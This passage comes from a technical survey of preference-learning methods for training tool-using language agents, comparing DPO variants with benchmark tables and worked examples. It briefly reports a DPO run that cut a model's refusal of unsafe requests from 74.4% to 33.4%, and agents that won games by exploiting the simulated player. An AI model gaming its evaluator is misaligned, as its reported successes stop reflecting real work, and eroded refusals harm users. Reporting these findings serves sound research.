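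Razin and colleagues saw the same thing in real models. They trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", and the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, on average over ten runs. "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. Sometimes the shift is harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the main gains went to variants such as a lower-case "yes". Even such a variant could be a problem in a tool call if the software can't parse it.

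The most serious example came from training models to refuse unsafe requests. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so DPO made one refusal less likely in favour of another. Llama-3-8B-Instruct began complying with more of the requests in the training set, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Pairs of tool calls may also be at risk of displacement, since they often differ in only one argument. However, Razin and colleagues found that the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement, while a score based on the model's internal representations of the two responses did.

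#### The SFT anchor

A common remedy adds the SFT loss on the preferred action:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}.$$

The second term, often called an SFT anchor, grows when the preferred action's own probability falls. In the toy model, it barely affects $h$ at the start, but once "Yes" has reached 51%, the term pushes $h$ back down about nine times as hard. Several DPO variants, including DPO-Positive (Pal et al., 2024), similarly modify the loss to keep the preferred response's probability from falling.

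In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the most distinct responses raised refusals further. The SFT term therefore helps, but it doesn't make up for badly chosen pairs.

The anchor also brings back cloning's main requirement, that the preferred behaviour be worth copying. DPO alone requires only a judgement that one attempt was better than another, but the anchor also trains the model to imitate the better attempt. If that attempt guessed "lamp" without asking and happened to be right, the anchor trains the agent to guess.

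### Where exploration comes in

The DPO loss does not make an agent try actions. It changes the probabilities of responses in recorded pairs. Pan and colleagues state this as a theorem that if a good response appears in no pair, DPO leaves its probability unchanged. Taken literally, the theorem is too strong for a real model, since "Yes" gained probability in Razin and colleagues' experiments without appearing in the pair. But such changes are side effects, and the loss does not depend on whether the unseen response is good.

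Any exploration has to happen while the preference pairs are collected. Chen and Yuille's method explores very little. The model proposes actions at states from the expert's trajectories, but these actions are never executed, so their outcomes are unknown. Chen and Yuille acknowledge that their agent therefore cannot discover new states. Training also makes a rejected action less likely even if it would have worked.

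Xiong and colleagues build exploration into how they collect pairs. In each round, one policy acts on the best estimate from the data so far, and another explores by trying something different. In practice, the second policy can be an earlier checkpoint of the model or the same model at a higher sampling temperature. Developers can also sample many attempts and pair the best with the worst. A verifier or judge then labels the new pairs, and training starts again. A fair test of preference learning therefore has to give competing methods the same chance to explore.

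## Does comparing failed attempts with successful ones help?

Comparing failed attempts with successful ones usually raises an agent's score by a few points, provided the agent can already do some of the tasks. Exploration-Based Trajectory Optimization (ETO), an early and influential method, outperformed both cloning and imitation of the agent's own successes. But its gains stopped after one or two rounds, and it made an untuned model worse. ETO also penalises good steps in failed attempts. The best evidence that preferences can teach an agent to gather information comes from a different set-up, in which the agent produces both attempts in each pair.

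### How ETO works

Song and colleagues introduced ETO in *Trial and Error*. The method has five steps:

1. Clone the expert by SFT on its trajectories.
2. Run the clone once on every training task. These are the same tasks that the expert demonstrated.
3. Compare the final rewards of the clone's attempt and the expert's. The higher-scoring trajectory becomes the preferred one. If the two tie, discard the pair.
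4. Train on the pairs with the DPO loss for whole trajectories, using the current model as the reference policy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the improved model.

In the refund example, an attempt that refunds both items scores 0, so ETO pairs it with the clerk's trajectory. An attempt that guesses "lamp" and happens to be right scores the same as the clerk's, so ETO discards it and doesn't correct the guessing.

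The agent does a modest amount of exploration, making one attempt per task, so a round yields at most 1,938 pairs for WebShop, 1,483 for ScienceWorld and 3,321 for ALFWorld. The expert's trajectory is nearly always the preferred one. The agent's attempt can be preferred only if the expert scored below full marks, as sometimes happened in WebShop, where the researchers kept GPT-4 trajectories that scored above 0.7.

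### What ETO gained over cloning

The main experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023, so the scores are now of historical interest. The table gives average rewards out of 100. Rejection sampling here means fine-tuning on the expert data plus the clone's own successful attempts. PPO is a standard online reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, unfamiliar | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar |
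|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Rejection sampling | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO came first on all five tests and improved on SFT with Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. Some of the gaps are small in absolute terms. The gain on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, for example, was seven more successes out of 134.

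Much of ETO's largest gain, 12 points on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, seems to come from partial credit, since the share of tasks completed rose only from 73.5% to 78.2%. Rejection sampling barely helped on these tasks. That fits the finding in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* that lowering the probability of rejected responses mainly affected behaviour outside the training distribution, and did so late in training. On ALFWorld, however, ETO gained more on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones.

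PPO's collapse on ALFWorld is weak evidence against online reinforcement learning, because a better-tuned run might have avoided it. Song and colleagues attribute the collapse to unstable training and ALFWorld's all-or-nothing reward.

In another baseline, Song and colleagues let the clone attempt each test task ten times and counted only the best result. On familiar ALFWorld tasks, this raised the score only from 60.0 to 62.1. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 60% chance of success, at least one would almost always have succeeded, so the clone varied its behaviour very little. ETO reached 68.6 with a single attempt, so it did more than make the clone's occasional successes more frequent.

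The researchers picked out two examples that suggest what changed. In WebShop, a customer wanted a hair treatment in the "3pc" option. The clone bought the right product without selecting the option and scored 0.5, while the ETO agent selected it and scored 1. In ScienceWorld, the task was to find an animal. The clone looked around the living room twice and then chose a finger painting, although it had just reasoned that the painting was not the target. The ETO agent saw no animal in the room, went outside and found a frog egg, which the task accepted. The ETO agent corrected an oversight in WebShop and seems to have gathered information better in ScienceWorld, but two examples can't show how common either kind of improvement was.

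### Why more rounds made the agent worse

Scores on WebShop and ScienceWorld rose for two rounds and then began to fall. On ALFWorld only the first round helped, and after the second and third the agent did worse than the original clone. The table above gives scores after two rounds for WebShop and ScienceWorld and after one for ALFWorld. These scores are slightly too high if the researchers chose the number of rounds by looking at test results.

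Song and colleagues suggest that the pairs soon stop providing new information. Every round reuses the same tasks and expert trajectories, and only the agent's attempts are new. As the agent improves, more of its attempts tie with the expert's and no longer form pairs. The remaining pairs come from tasks it keeps failing, with the same preferred trajectory each time, and the model overfits to them. ALFWorld's reward makes this worse because it gives an attempt that nearly succeeds the same score as one that makes no progress.

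The moving reference policy may add to the problem. ETO resets it at the start of each round, so nothing in the loss keeps the model close to the original clone. Suppose each round reached DPO's ideal policy for the same reward $r$. After $k$ rounds, the policy would be

$$\pi_k(e \mid u) \propto \pi_{\text{clone}}(e \mid u)\, e^{k\,r(u,e)/\beta}.$$

Three rounds with $\beta = 0.1$ would therefore allow as much drift as one round with $\beta$ at about 0.033.

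*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* describes another possible cause, the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of an already unlikely action, most of the freed probability goes to the action that was already most likely. DPO on whole trajectories is susceptible to this because, after the two attempts diverge, the failed one passes through situations that the preferred one never reached. In those situations, the loss lowers the probability of the recorded action without raising that of any particular alternative.

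Suppose the agent is on the wrong product page, where it repeats its search with probability 0.7, goes back with probability 0.2 and buys the product with probability 0.1. In the failed attempt, it bought the product. A gradient step that lowers the log probability of buying reduces the logit for buying in proportion to $1 - 0.1$ and raises the logits for searching and going back in proportion to their current probabilities, 0.7 and 0.2. A step of size 1 changes the three probabilities to 0.83, 0.14 and 0.02. The agent is now less likely to buy the wrong product, but it is also less likely to go back, which was probably the right move, and more likely to repeat its search.

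Song and colleagues did not measure this effect, so it remains a possible explanation. The effect would get stronger during training as the rejected actions become rarer.

### Starting without an expert

Song and colleagues also tested whether ETO could work without expert trajectories. They skipped cloning, had the untuned Llama-2-7B-Chat attempt WebShop tasks with more randomness, and paired its better attempts with its worse ones.

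| Training on the model's own attempts | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| ETO alone | 12.5 |
| Rejection sampling alone | 48.4 |
| Rejection sampling, then ETO | 51.2 |

ETO alone left the model worse than it started, while SFT on its own successes added more than 30 points. A likely reason is that the untuned model mostly lacked basic skills, such as searching sensibly, choosing a product and completing the purchase. SFT on successes makes these steps more likely. DPO does little to teach skills that appear in both the successful and the failed attempt, and it can make both attempts less likely.

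The quality of the pairs probably mattered too. The untuned model completed only 7.5% of test tasks, so in many pairs the better attempt would also have failed. ETO still trains the model to prefer these attempts, whereas rejection sampling leaves them out.

This version of ETO could hardly have started on ALFWorld, where the untuned model scored 0. If every attempt fails under an all-or-nothing reward, all attempts get the same reward, so there are no pairs of better and worse attempts to train on. Preference learning needs an agent that sometimes succeeds, or at least does visibly better on some attempts than on others. In these experiments, most of that ability came from cloning. Even after rejection sampling and ETO, the model scored 12 points below the one that had only cloned the expert.

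### Good steps in failed attempts

Song and colleagues acknowledge that they treat a failed attempt in their pairs as wrong from the beginning, even though the agent may have made its first mistake halfway through. DPO therefore penalises the mistake and any good steps after the two attempts diverge. Working out which steps caused success or failure is known as credit assignment. *InT* (2026), which studies the same problem in reasoning tasks, warns that misplaced credit can overwhelm the useful signal in attempts with hundreds of steps.

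With enough varied pairs, some of these errors average out. Suppose an agent reads the refund policy on half of its attempts, and succeeds 70% of the time when it does and 40% when it doesn't. It has then read the policy in 64% of its successful attempts and 33% of its failed ones. If a developer pairs successes with failures at random, a third of the rejected attempts push the agent away from reading the policy, but training on the pairs still encourages reading it overall.

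This averaging fails in ETO for good actions that the expert never needed. Suppose the agent refunds both items, realises its mistake, apologises and tries to reverse the extra refund. If the reversal works, the attempt scores 1, which ties with the clerk's score, so ETO leaves it out of the training set. If the shop's tools can't reverse the refund, the attempt scores 0 and DPO makes the apology less likely. So when the expert has a perfect score, ETO never directly rewards the agent for recovering from a mistake, and it penalises attempts at recovery that fail. Recovery is the skill that cloned agents lack when errors compound, though ETO may still reduce compounding by preventing first mistakes.

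Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TGPO*, measured how often the same web-browsing action received conflicting labels. They ran each task several times and labelled every action right if its attempt succeeded and wrong if it failed. One task was to search for Coca-Cola, sort the results by price and add the first item to the cart. Clicking the sort button was labelled right in an attempt that succeeded and wrong in one that failed later. Such conflicts affected 39% of the data for Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on real websites, and 27% for 50 shopping tasks on the Chinese site Taobao.

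The researchers then merged identical pages from different attempts into a tree, which let them judge each action by where it could lead. They tested this with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from separate good and bad examples rather than pairs. Labels from the tree raised KTO's success rate from 27.1% to 34.4% on Online-Mind2Web and from 72.9% to 77.6% on the Taobao tasks. With the original labels, KTO did worse on Online-Mind2Web than SFT, which scored 31.8%. The original labels may harm ETO less than KTO, because actions shared by both attempts in an ETO pair could cancel.

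In theory, DPO can assign credit more finely than this suggests. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues prove that a model trained with DPO on whole responses can represent any division of the reward among individual tokens. But the training data may not be enough to identify the right division. If an attempt with two actions earned one point, giving all the credit to the first action fits that score as well as giving it all to the second, and only other attempts can show which is right. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes DPO's token-level credit as theoretically elegant but hard to extract.

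### Comparing sub-tasks

In *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) propose comparing stretches of several actions. They argue that comparing whole attempts is too coarse to show where a long task went wrong. Judging every action separately gives noisy estimates unless the developer does many test runs for each one. Some actions are also valuable only together, such as going to the fridge, opening it and taking the apple.

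Their method, hierarchical preference learning (HPL), starts from a clone of GPT-4o's successful trajectories. GPT-4o then divides each expert trajectory into sub-tasks, such as finding an object or cleaning it. At the start of each sub-task, the clone writes its own sequence of the same number of actions, which becomes the rejected half of a pair. To score a group of actions $G$, the researchers carry it out, let the clone finish the task $M$ times from there, and average the final rewards:

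$$\hat r(G) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} R_j.$$

If the agent cleans an apple and then puts it in the fridge in two of three continuations, the group scores 0.67. The experiments used five continuations per group.

Training begins with short groups where the expert's score is far above the clone's, and gradually adds longer groups and closer comparisons. The full loss combines SFT on the expert trajectories with three DPO losses, one on whole attempts, one on what follows each single step, and one on groups.

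The table gives average scores for two Qwen2.5 models across ALFWorld, WebShop and InterCode-SQL, a benchmark of database queries. Each result is a mean of three training runs.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.0 | 60.9 |
| Rejection sampling | 53.8 | 62.2 |
| ETO | 55.4 | 63.5 |
| DPO on single steps | 55.5 | 63.8 |
| HPL | 59.4 | 67.3 |

These results partly confirm Song and colleagues' findings. ETO again outperforms SFT and rejection sampling, but it leads rejection sampling by only 1.3 to 1.6 points. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it improves WebShop rewards over SFT by 1.2 points, compared with 4.3 in the original experiment.

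HPL did clearly better than ETO, especially on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, where the larger model reached 84.1% against ETO's 77.9%. Removing the group comparisons lowered performance more than removing either of the other two kinds of comparison. However, finding meaningful sub-tasks was less important than the argument implies, since cutting trajectories every three actions still gave the larger model an average of 66.3. The order of training mattered more. In a separate comparison, presenting all the groups at once lowered the average from 67.8 to 65.3, so the gradual schedule may account for more than half of HPL's lead over ETO.

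Gao and colleagues also offer a theorem that group comparisons can greatly reduce noise while adding a bias of at most $\epsilon$. It requires groups of length

$$k = \left\lceil \log_\gamma \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon}{2\beta R_{\max}} \right\rceil,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount per step and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. With the paper's $\beta$ of 0.3, a maximum reward of 1, a discount of 0.9 and a bias of 0.1, the groups would need 39 actions. ALFWorld stops an attempt after 30 turns, and a discount closer to 1, which suits these benchmarks better, makes the required length greater still. The case for groups of about three actions therefore rests on the experiments.

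HPL also collects far more data. For the smaller model on ALFWorld, it uses ETO's pairs, which took about 30,000 model calls, along with single-step pairs that took about 750,000 and sub-task pairs that took about 221,000, for a total of roughly a million. Gao and colleagues did not give rejection sampling a similar number of calls, so the comparison can't show how much of HPL's advantage comes from better credit assignment and how much from the extra calls.

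### Learning to investigate from one's own attempts

An ETO agent acts in its environment during training but may not learn to gather information. In the drawer task, ETO would train the agent to prefer the informed expert's drawer to the clone's wrong guess. Since the key moves every time, each drawer would be preferred as often as rejected, and the comparisons would cancel out. If the clone ever read the note and found the key, its attempt would tie with the expert's and ETO would discard it.

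*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using no expert. Its method, PAPRIKA, trains an agent on ten kinds of task in which it must gather information to succeed. These include twenty questions, Wordle, battleship, murder mysteries and customer service, where the agent must question a simulated customer. Programs run some of the tasks and GPT-4o-mini runs the others.

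Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted most tasks 20 times, with a high sampling temperature to vary the attempts. The researchers first fine-tuned it on 17,181 of its own successful attempts. They then trained it using DPO with an SFT term on 5,260 pairs of attempts, one pair per task. Each pair contained the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns, marked as preferred, and a rejected attempt chosen at random from those that failed or took much longer.

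This choice of pairs rewards efficient investigation. In twenty questions, the agent may find the answer in both attempts, but it will usually finish sooner in the one where it asks more informative questions. Because the agent made both attempts itself, the preferred one never relies on knowledge the agent could not have obtained.

Averaged over the ten kinds of task, the success rate rose by 47% of its original value, and the agent generally needed fewer turns. In one game where the answer was an orca, the original model failed on all four attempts. It asked whether the animal was a human after establishing that it lived in water. The trained model got the answer with its ninth question, although it had asked whether the animal was a shark after learning that it was a mammal.

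#### Does the skill transfer?

Higher scores on familiar games could come from learning tricks specific to each one, so Tajwar and colleagues also tested the agent on kinds of task left out of training. One was a bandit task, in which the agent presses buttons 20 times in total and then names the one that gives the highest reward on average. After training only on the other nine kinds of task, its success rate rose from 42.25% to 62.25%. The agent usually improved when other kinds of task were left out in turn, though its gain on mastermind, a code-breaking game, was minimal. These results are the strongest evidence that preference training can teach an agent to explore during a task.

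On a more standard bandit test, which counts the rewards lost along the way, the trained model beat the original when there were few arms, but the advantage disappeared as the number of arms grew. The method also depends on the starting model finding a good strategy by chance. Even with 100 attempts per task, that model solved only 38.9% of the mastermind training tasks at least once.

An agent may also learn to exploit the language model that runs the game. The researchers manually checked 200 supposedly successful attempts and found three in which this had happened. In one, the simulated player revealed the secret city after a wrong guess.

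#### How much of this is due to preferences?

The first stage was rejection sampling, so we can't credit all of the 47% gain to preference learning. Tajwar and colleagues tested the model before and after the second (preference) stage on four kinds of task, and it improved on all four. That supports the use of failed attempts, but the second stage also included more SFT on the fastest successes. A control that trained only on those successes would separate the two effects.

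The choice of tasks clearly mattered. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model on 100,000 ordinary conversations between people and GPT-4, it became worse at these tasks, so practice with long conversations was not enough. They also tried favouring training tasks on which the agent's results varied most relative to their average, measured by

$$\nu = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}{\text{average score}}.$$

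Tasks with a high $\nu$ are more likely to give pairs with a real difference to learn from. After three rounds of twenty questions, choosing these tasks raised success by only 1.4 percentage points over choosing tasks at random.

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) makes a similar case for training on varied tasks, using reinforcement learning. It argues that agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning often settle on a fixed policy and struggle to explore on new tasks, whereas training them to adapt quickly across many tasks forces them to learn when to investigate and when to act. That argument does not depend on preference pairs. Tajwar and colleagues chose DPO because it needs less computing power, and they expect online reinforcement learning on the same tasks to work better.

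## What changes when single tool calls are compared?

Comparing two actions taken in the same situation stops preference training from penalising the good steps of a failed attempt. But the final reward scores a whole attempt, so the developer needs another way to tell which action was better. Methods that compare single actions have improved on cloning by nearly 20 points when the clone was weak and by two or three when it was strong. In two of the four methods compared here, the student never acts in the environment during training, so its own exploration can't explain their gains.

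### From whole attempts to single actions

In the refund example, a single-action pair contains only the clerk's decision to read the policy and the hasty agent's refund of both items, so the margin in the DPO loss shrinks to

$$\beta\left[\ell_{\text{policy}} - \ell_{\text{both}}\right],$$

where $\ell$ is again an action's log ratio. Nothing the agent did afterwards enters the loss. If it went on to apologise and try to reverse the refund, training no longer makes the apology less likely. The loss also stops teaching the agent to ask which item the customer means, unless another pair covers that step.

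*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pre-training, calls this the most important choice in turning a web agent's step-by-step checks into preference data. It recommends finding two attempts that reached the same page and then took different actions, one that an automatic checker passed and one that it failed. For example, one attempt might set a priority field to High, as the goal required, while the other set it to Low.

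A checker can judge a form field on the spot. Reading a refund policy is harder to judge, because its value depends on what the agent does next. The standard measure is the final reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then carries on as usual:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid \text{take } a \text{ in } s, \text{ then follow } \pi\right].$$

Estimating which tool call is better requires running the agent to the end of the task after each one, and a single run gives a noisy estimate. Suppose the agent completes a refund 80% of the time after reading the policy and 40% of the time after skipping it. A developer who runs each option once and keeps the pair only when the outcomes differ will keep it 56% of the time. About 86% of the kept pairs will favour reading the policy, and the other 14% will wrongly favour skipping it.

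Four methods handle this differently. Chen and colleagues trained their tool-use model, TP-LLaMA, on branches that ChatGPT had abandoned while searching for an answer. Chen and Yuille ignore outcomes in Agentic-DPO and assume the expert was right. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, return to a saved state and try the alternatives. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) extends a planning system called ToolGraph by looking for the point where a successful and a failed attempt diverge.

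| Method | Who produced the rejected action? | In whose situation? | Why did it count as worse? | Did anyone run the environment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP-LLaMA | ChatGPT | ChatGPT's, on its successful path | It led away from the path that reached an answer | Yes, ChatGPT did during its search |
| Agentic-DPO | The model in training | The expert's | It differed from the expert's action | No |
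| Davinci-Tool | The cloned model | The clone's own | The attempt then failed a verifier | Yes, from a restored state |
| ToolGraph | The agent, in a failed attempt | The agent's own | The attempt failed, and the benchmark's answer key did not contradict the label | Yes, in ordinary full attempts |

### Failed branches from an expert's search

Each demonstration in ToolBench is a search tree. ChatGPT called one web service after another to answer a request, and when it got stuck, it returned to an earlier point and tried a different call. It stopped when it had an answer or reached a limit. Earlier training used only the successful path through each tree.

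Chen and colleagues also used the abandoned branches. At each fork along the successful path, they paired the call that stayed on the path, as the preferred action, with each abandoned call, as the rejected one. This produced 69,393 pairs. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on successful paths and then ran DPO on 8,202 of the pairs.

Averaged over six sets of test requests, the pass rate rose from 53% after SFT to 65% after DPO. An attempt passed if the model answered within 200 actions and the answer contained no words such as "sorry". The model also searched less, averaging 22.62 steps instead of 32.06. This is consistent with its training on the pairs to begin with the call that ChatGPT reached only after backtracking. ChatGPT, acting as judge, preferred the model's solutions to its own 65% of the time, up from 61%.

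These results are now mainly of historical interest, and the original pass rate is biased towards models that always give some answer. By that measure, the gain over SFT was 12 points. Under a revised definition, a version of GPT-3.5 also judged whether the answer resolved the request or whether the request was impossible with the available tools. The gain was then 7 points with one version of the judge (from 29% to 36%) and 3 points with another (from 50% to 53%).

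In one example, a user wanted two kinds of information from the video site Vimeo and a link to a YouTube video, but the Vimeo tools were not working. The SFT model kept calling them and gave up after eight paths. TP-LLaMA tried two of the Vimeo tools, then switched to the YouTube tool and returned only the YouTube link. Moving on after an error is a real improvement, but the original pass rate is flawed because it counts this partial answer as a complete success.

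The student does no exploring itself, so it learns to avoid ChatGPT's mistakes, which may differ from the student's own. An abandoned call may also have been good if ChatGPT went wrong only later.

Adding more of this data did not reliably help. On requests that combined tools from different categories, the pass rate was 61% with the amounts of data Chen and colleagues chose. It fell to 36% when they used about 44,000 SFT examples and 41,000 pairs, almost the same as with SFT alone (35%). They suspect overfitting. The 61% may be somewhat inflated, since they seem to have chosen the amounts partly by looking at results on this test.

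### Predicting the student's mistakes

Agentic-DPO rejects the student's own most likely departure from the expert at each step, and nobody carries that action out.

The method also uses data augmentation in both the SFT and preference stages. Some altered examples express the same tool call in another format or under another name. Others insert a wrong call and its error message into the history just before the expert's action. In one example, the agent calls a product tool with a customer's ID, gets an error, and then makes the order lookup the expert made. This gives the model practice at recovering from a mistake, and it works with ordinary SFT.

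The table shows success rates for Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over three training runs. Mind2Web tests single steps in recorded web sessions. DFT is a modified form of SFT, and GRPO is an online reinforcement learning method.

| Training | τ-bench retail | StableToolBench | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 65.2 | 35.2 |
| SFT | 21.7 | 78.5 | 45.6 |
| SFT with augmentation | 23.8 | 92.2 | 52.4 |
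| DFT | 33.0 | 93.0 | 55.6 |
| ETO | 20.9 | 92.5 | 56.8 |
| GRPO | 40.0 | 88.6 | not run |
| Agentic-DPO | 41.4 | 94.1 | 64.4 |

The source of the improvement depends on the benchmark. On StableToolBench, augmentation accounts for 13.7 of the 15.6 points that Agentic-DPO gains over SFT. The scoring seems to compare single calls with the recorded ones, so a model trained to handle different formats has a clear advantage. On τ-bench retail, where the agent has to complete a whole conversation, augmentation adds only 2.1 points and the preference stage adds 17.6.

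Some of those 17.6 points may come from extra supervised training, because the preference stage keeps applying the SFT loss. The paper has no run that continues augmented SFT for as long. DFT, which uses no rejected actions, also achieves about half of the improvement over augmented SFT. The absolute scores need caution too, because Chen and Yuille train on τ-bench's released retail trajectories and test on its released retail tasks, and they don't describe keeping the two apart.

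On retail, ETO's scores have a standard deviation of 11.8 points between runs, compared with 3.5 for Agentic-DPO. Chen and Yuille attribute ETO's larger spread to the high variance of learning from full trajectories. The 1.4-point lead over GRPO is too small to count as a difference.

Even so, Agentic-DPO kept up with online reinforcement learning without any exploration, which is striking. For this model, the main weakness on retail tasks may have been poor choices in situations that the expert trajectories already covered. An Agentic-DPO training step took 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, while a GRPO step took 13.6 times as long because the agent had to complete new conversations.

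SFT remained essential. When Chen and Yuille skipped the initial SFT stage for a 2-billion-parameter model, its StableToolBench score fell from the untuned model's 45.2% to 0%, because its outputs no longer followed the required format and the software rejected every one. When they kept the initial stage but dropped the SFT term during preference training, the model scored 72.5%, compared with 90.9% for the full method and 83.4% for augmented SFT alone. Preference training without the SFT term had therefore made the model worse.

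The preference stage did help on a benchmark not used in training. Plain cloning, through SFT on a separate tool-use dataset, lowered the 9-billion-parameter model's score on BFCL's live tests, which use requests from real users, from 56.1% to 51.5%. Agentic-DPO on the same dataset raised it to 57.2%.

Chen and Yuille recommend the method for tasks where expert trajectories cover the important decisions. They expect online interaction to help more when the agent has to explore far beyond those trajectories.

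### Trying the alternatives

To learn what would have happened after a different action, the agent has to take it. *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024), an early example, searched a tree of possible actions on web pages, choosing branches with a rule from the same family as UCB. A language model rated the options on each page, and the researchers combined its ratings with the branches' success rates to decide which actions to prefer.

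On a real booking website, the success rate of Llama-3-70B rose from 18.6% to 81.7% after a day of data collection. It reached 95.4% when the agent could also search during the test tasks. But searching requires undoing actions, which live websites often don't allow. Putta and colleagues warn that an agent searching by itself could make serious mistakes in sensitive settings, such as bank transfers.

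Davinci-Tool avoids this problem by working in artificial environments whose state the developer can save and restore. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on 30,395 demonstrations that had passed automatic checks. They then built preference pairs in five steps:

1. The clone completes a task once, always choosing its most likely output. The software saves the state before up to ten of its decisions.
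2. At each saved state, the clone samples two alternatives to the decision it made.
3. The software restores the state, carries out an alternative and lets the clone finish the task.
4. A verifier checks every finished attempt.
5. If one decision led to success and another to failure, the two form a pair. Only these two decisions enter the DPO loss.

A task therefore needs at most 21 complete runs, one for the original attempt and two for each saved state. After the compared action, the clone again always chooses its most likely output, which removes one source of randomness. A single continuation can still mislabel a good action, but both actions get the same treatment, so errors can favour either one and should partly cancel over many pairs.

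This procedure yielded 1,150 pairs. The table shows the scores before and after each stage of training. The τ²-bench score averages retail and telecom, the BFCL score covers its multi-turn tasks, and MCP-Atlas tests agents on real tool servers.

| Training | τ²-bench | BFCL | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 30.4 | 16.9 |
| SFT | 85.1 | 60.6 | 52.8 |
| SFT and DPO | 88.2 | 62.8 | 56.2 |

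SFT produced about nine tenths of the improvement on each benchmark. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that cloning leaves an agent badly short of experience, at least when the demonstrations are this numerous and varied. The gains after SFT are small in absolute terms. On τ²-bench, the agent completed seven more of the 114 retail tasks, while telecom stayed at 96.5%. On MCP-Atlas, the 3.4-point gain is three more tasks out of 89.

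The largest gain on BFCL, from 47.0% to 55.0%, came on tasks where the user leaves out a detail that a function needs, so the agent has to notice and ask for it. This suggests that the comparisons improved information gathering. However, the score fell from 63.0% to 61.5% on tasks where a function the agent needs is missing.

Yuan and colleagues did not test SFT on the preferred decisions alone, so part of the gain might come from having more good examples. The method also explores only slightly beyond what the clone usually does. Restoring the state makes unusual actions safe to try, but the clone still has to generate them.

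### Where a success and a failure diverge

Many environments can't return to an arbitrary earlier state, so Tang instead uses attempts the agent has already made. If the agent has both succeeded and failed at the same task, the software looks for a moment in the successful attempt that resembles one in the failed attempt. The two moments must involve the same record, such as an order, and the same unfinished goal, and at least 40% of the combined facts the agent knows at those moments must match. If the next actions differ, they form a pair. When no such moment exists, the software compares the messages in order and looks for the first difference.

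The first difference between a successful and a failed attempt is often not the mistake. Tang used τ²-bench's annotations of correct actions to discard pairs in which the rejected action was right or the successful attempt had already gone wrong. This removed 57% of the candidate pairs in retail and 26% in airline. A developer without these annotations would have trained on many of the misleading pairs.

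Tang tested Qwen3.5-9B on 375 tasks from four areas of customer service. The model alone had an average reward of 0.304. ToolGraph, which suggests an order for tool calls based on earlier successes, raised this to 0.338 without changing the model's weights. Adding DPO, with a final dataset of only 161 pairs, raised it to 0.355, equivalent to about six more completed tasks than with ToolGraph alone.

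Even this modest gain is probably an overestimate, because the pairs came from the same tasks as the test and Tang chose the best of 16 training configurations partly by its test score. DPO improved the average result on 40 airline and retail tasks and worsened it on 25, a difference that could be due to chance.

In telecom, DPO made almost no difference. In about half of the attempts, the agent used all 50 steps looking up information and never tried to fix anything. When it did act, it was nearly always right. Training on pairs of correct and incorrect actions does not directly teach the agent when to stop looking.

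The unsuccessful configurations show the risk of likelihood displacement, in which training makes the preferred actions less likely even as their margin over the rejected ones grows. In the best run, the preferred actions ended slightly more likely than under the reference policy, with a margin of 2.83. Another run had a margin of 5.05 and would have looked better by DPO loss alone, but its preferred actions had become much less likely, and the agent lost much of its ability on airline and retail tasks.

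An earlier version failed for a different reason. Tang trained it without ToolGraph's planning instructions in the prompt but used it with them, and its average reward fell from 0.349 to 0.296. Both actions in a pair need to follow the same history, which should also resemble what the agent will see in use.

### Why ETO's single-step version collapsed

Song and colleagues had already tried single-step comparisons on WebShop when they introduced ETO. They gave the clone the first few steps of an expert trajectory and let it finish the task from there. They then paired the clone's first action with the expert's action at the same step, and labeled the action from the trajectory with the higher final reward as preferred.

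Training on comparisons of single steps, with the same settings as for whole trajectories, reduced the clone's average reward from 63.1 to 8.3, less than half of the untuned model's score. Lowering the learning rate tenfold and raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 prevented the collapse, but the reward was still only 62.8. Combining single steps with whole trajectories gave 64.3, below the 67.4 for whole trajectories alone.

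#### Biased labels

Song and colleagues suspect that final rewards were a poor measure of the quality of single actions. Their comparison was also biased, because they scored the expert's action by the expert's final reward and the clone's action by the clone's. The clone earned full marks on only 33% of the WebShop test tasks. Suppose it does as well on the training tasks as on the test tasks, and its first search is always as good as the expert's. When the expert earns full marks, the clone's search will still lose the comparison about two thirds of the time.

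These errors all push the model away from its own actions, so adding more pairs would not cancel them out. In Davinci-Tool, by contrast, the same clone finishes the task after both actions. The actions in ETO's single-step pairs also started from the same state but lacked a shared way of continuing, so a shared starting state can't explain why later methods did better.

#### Settings that let the policy drift

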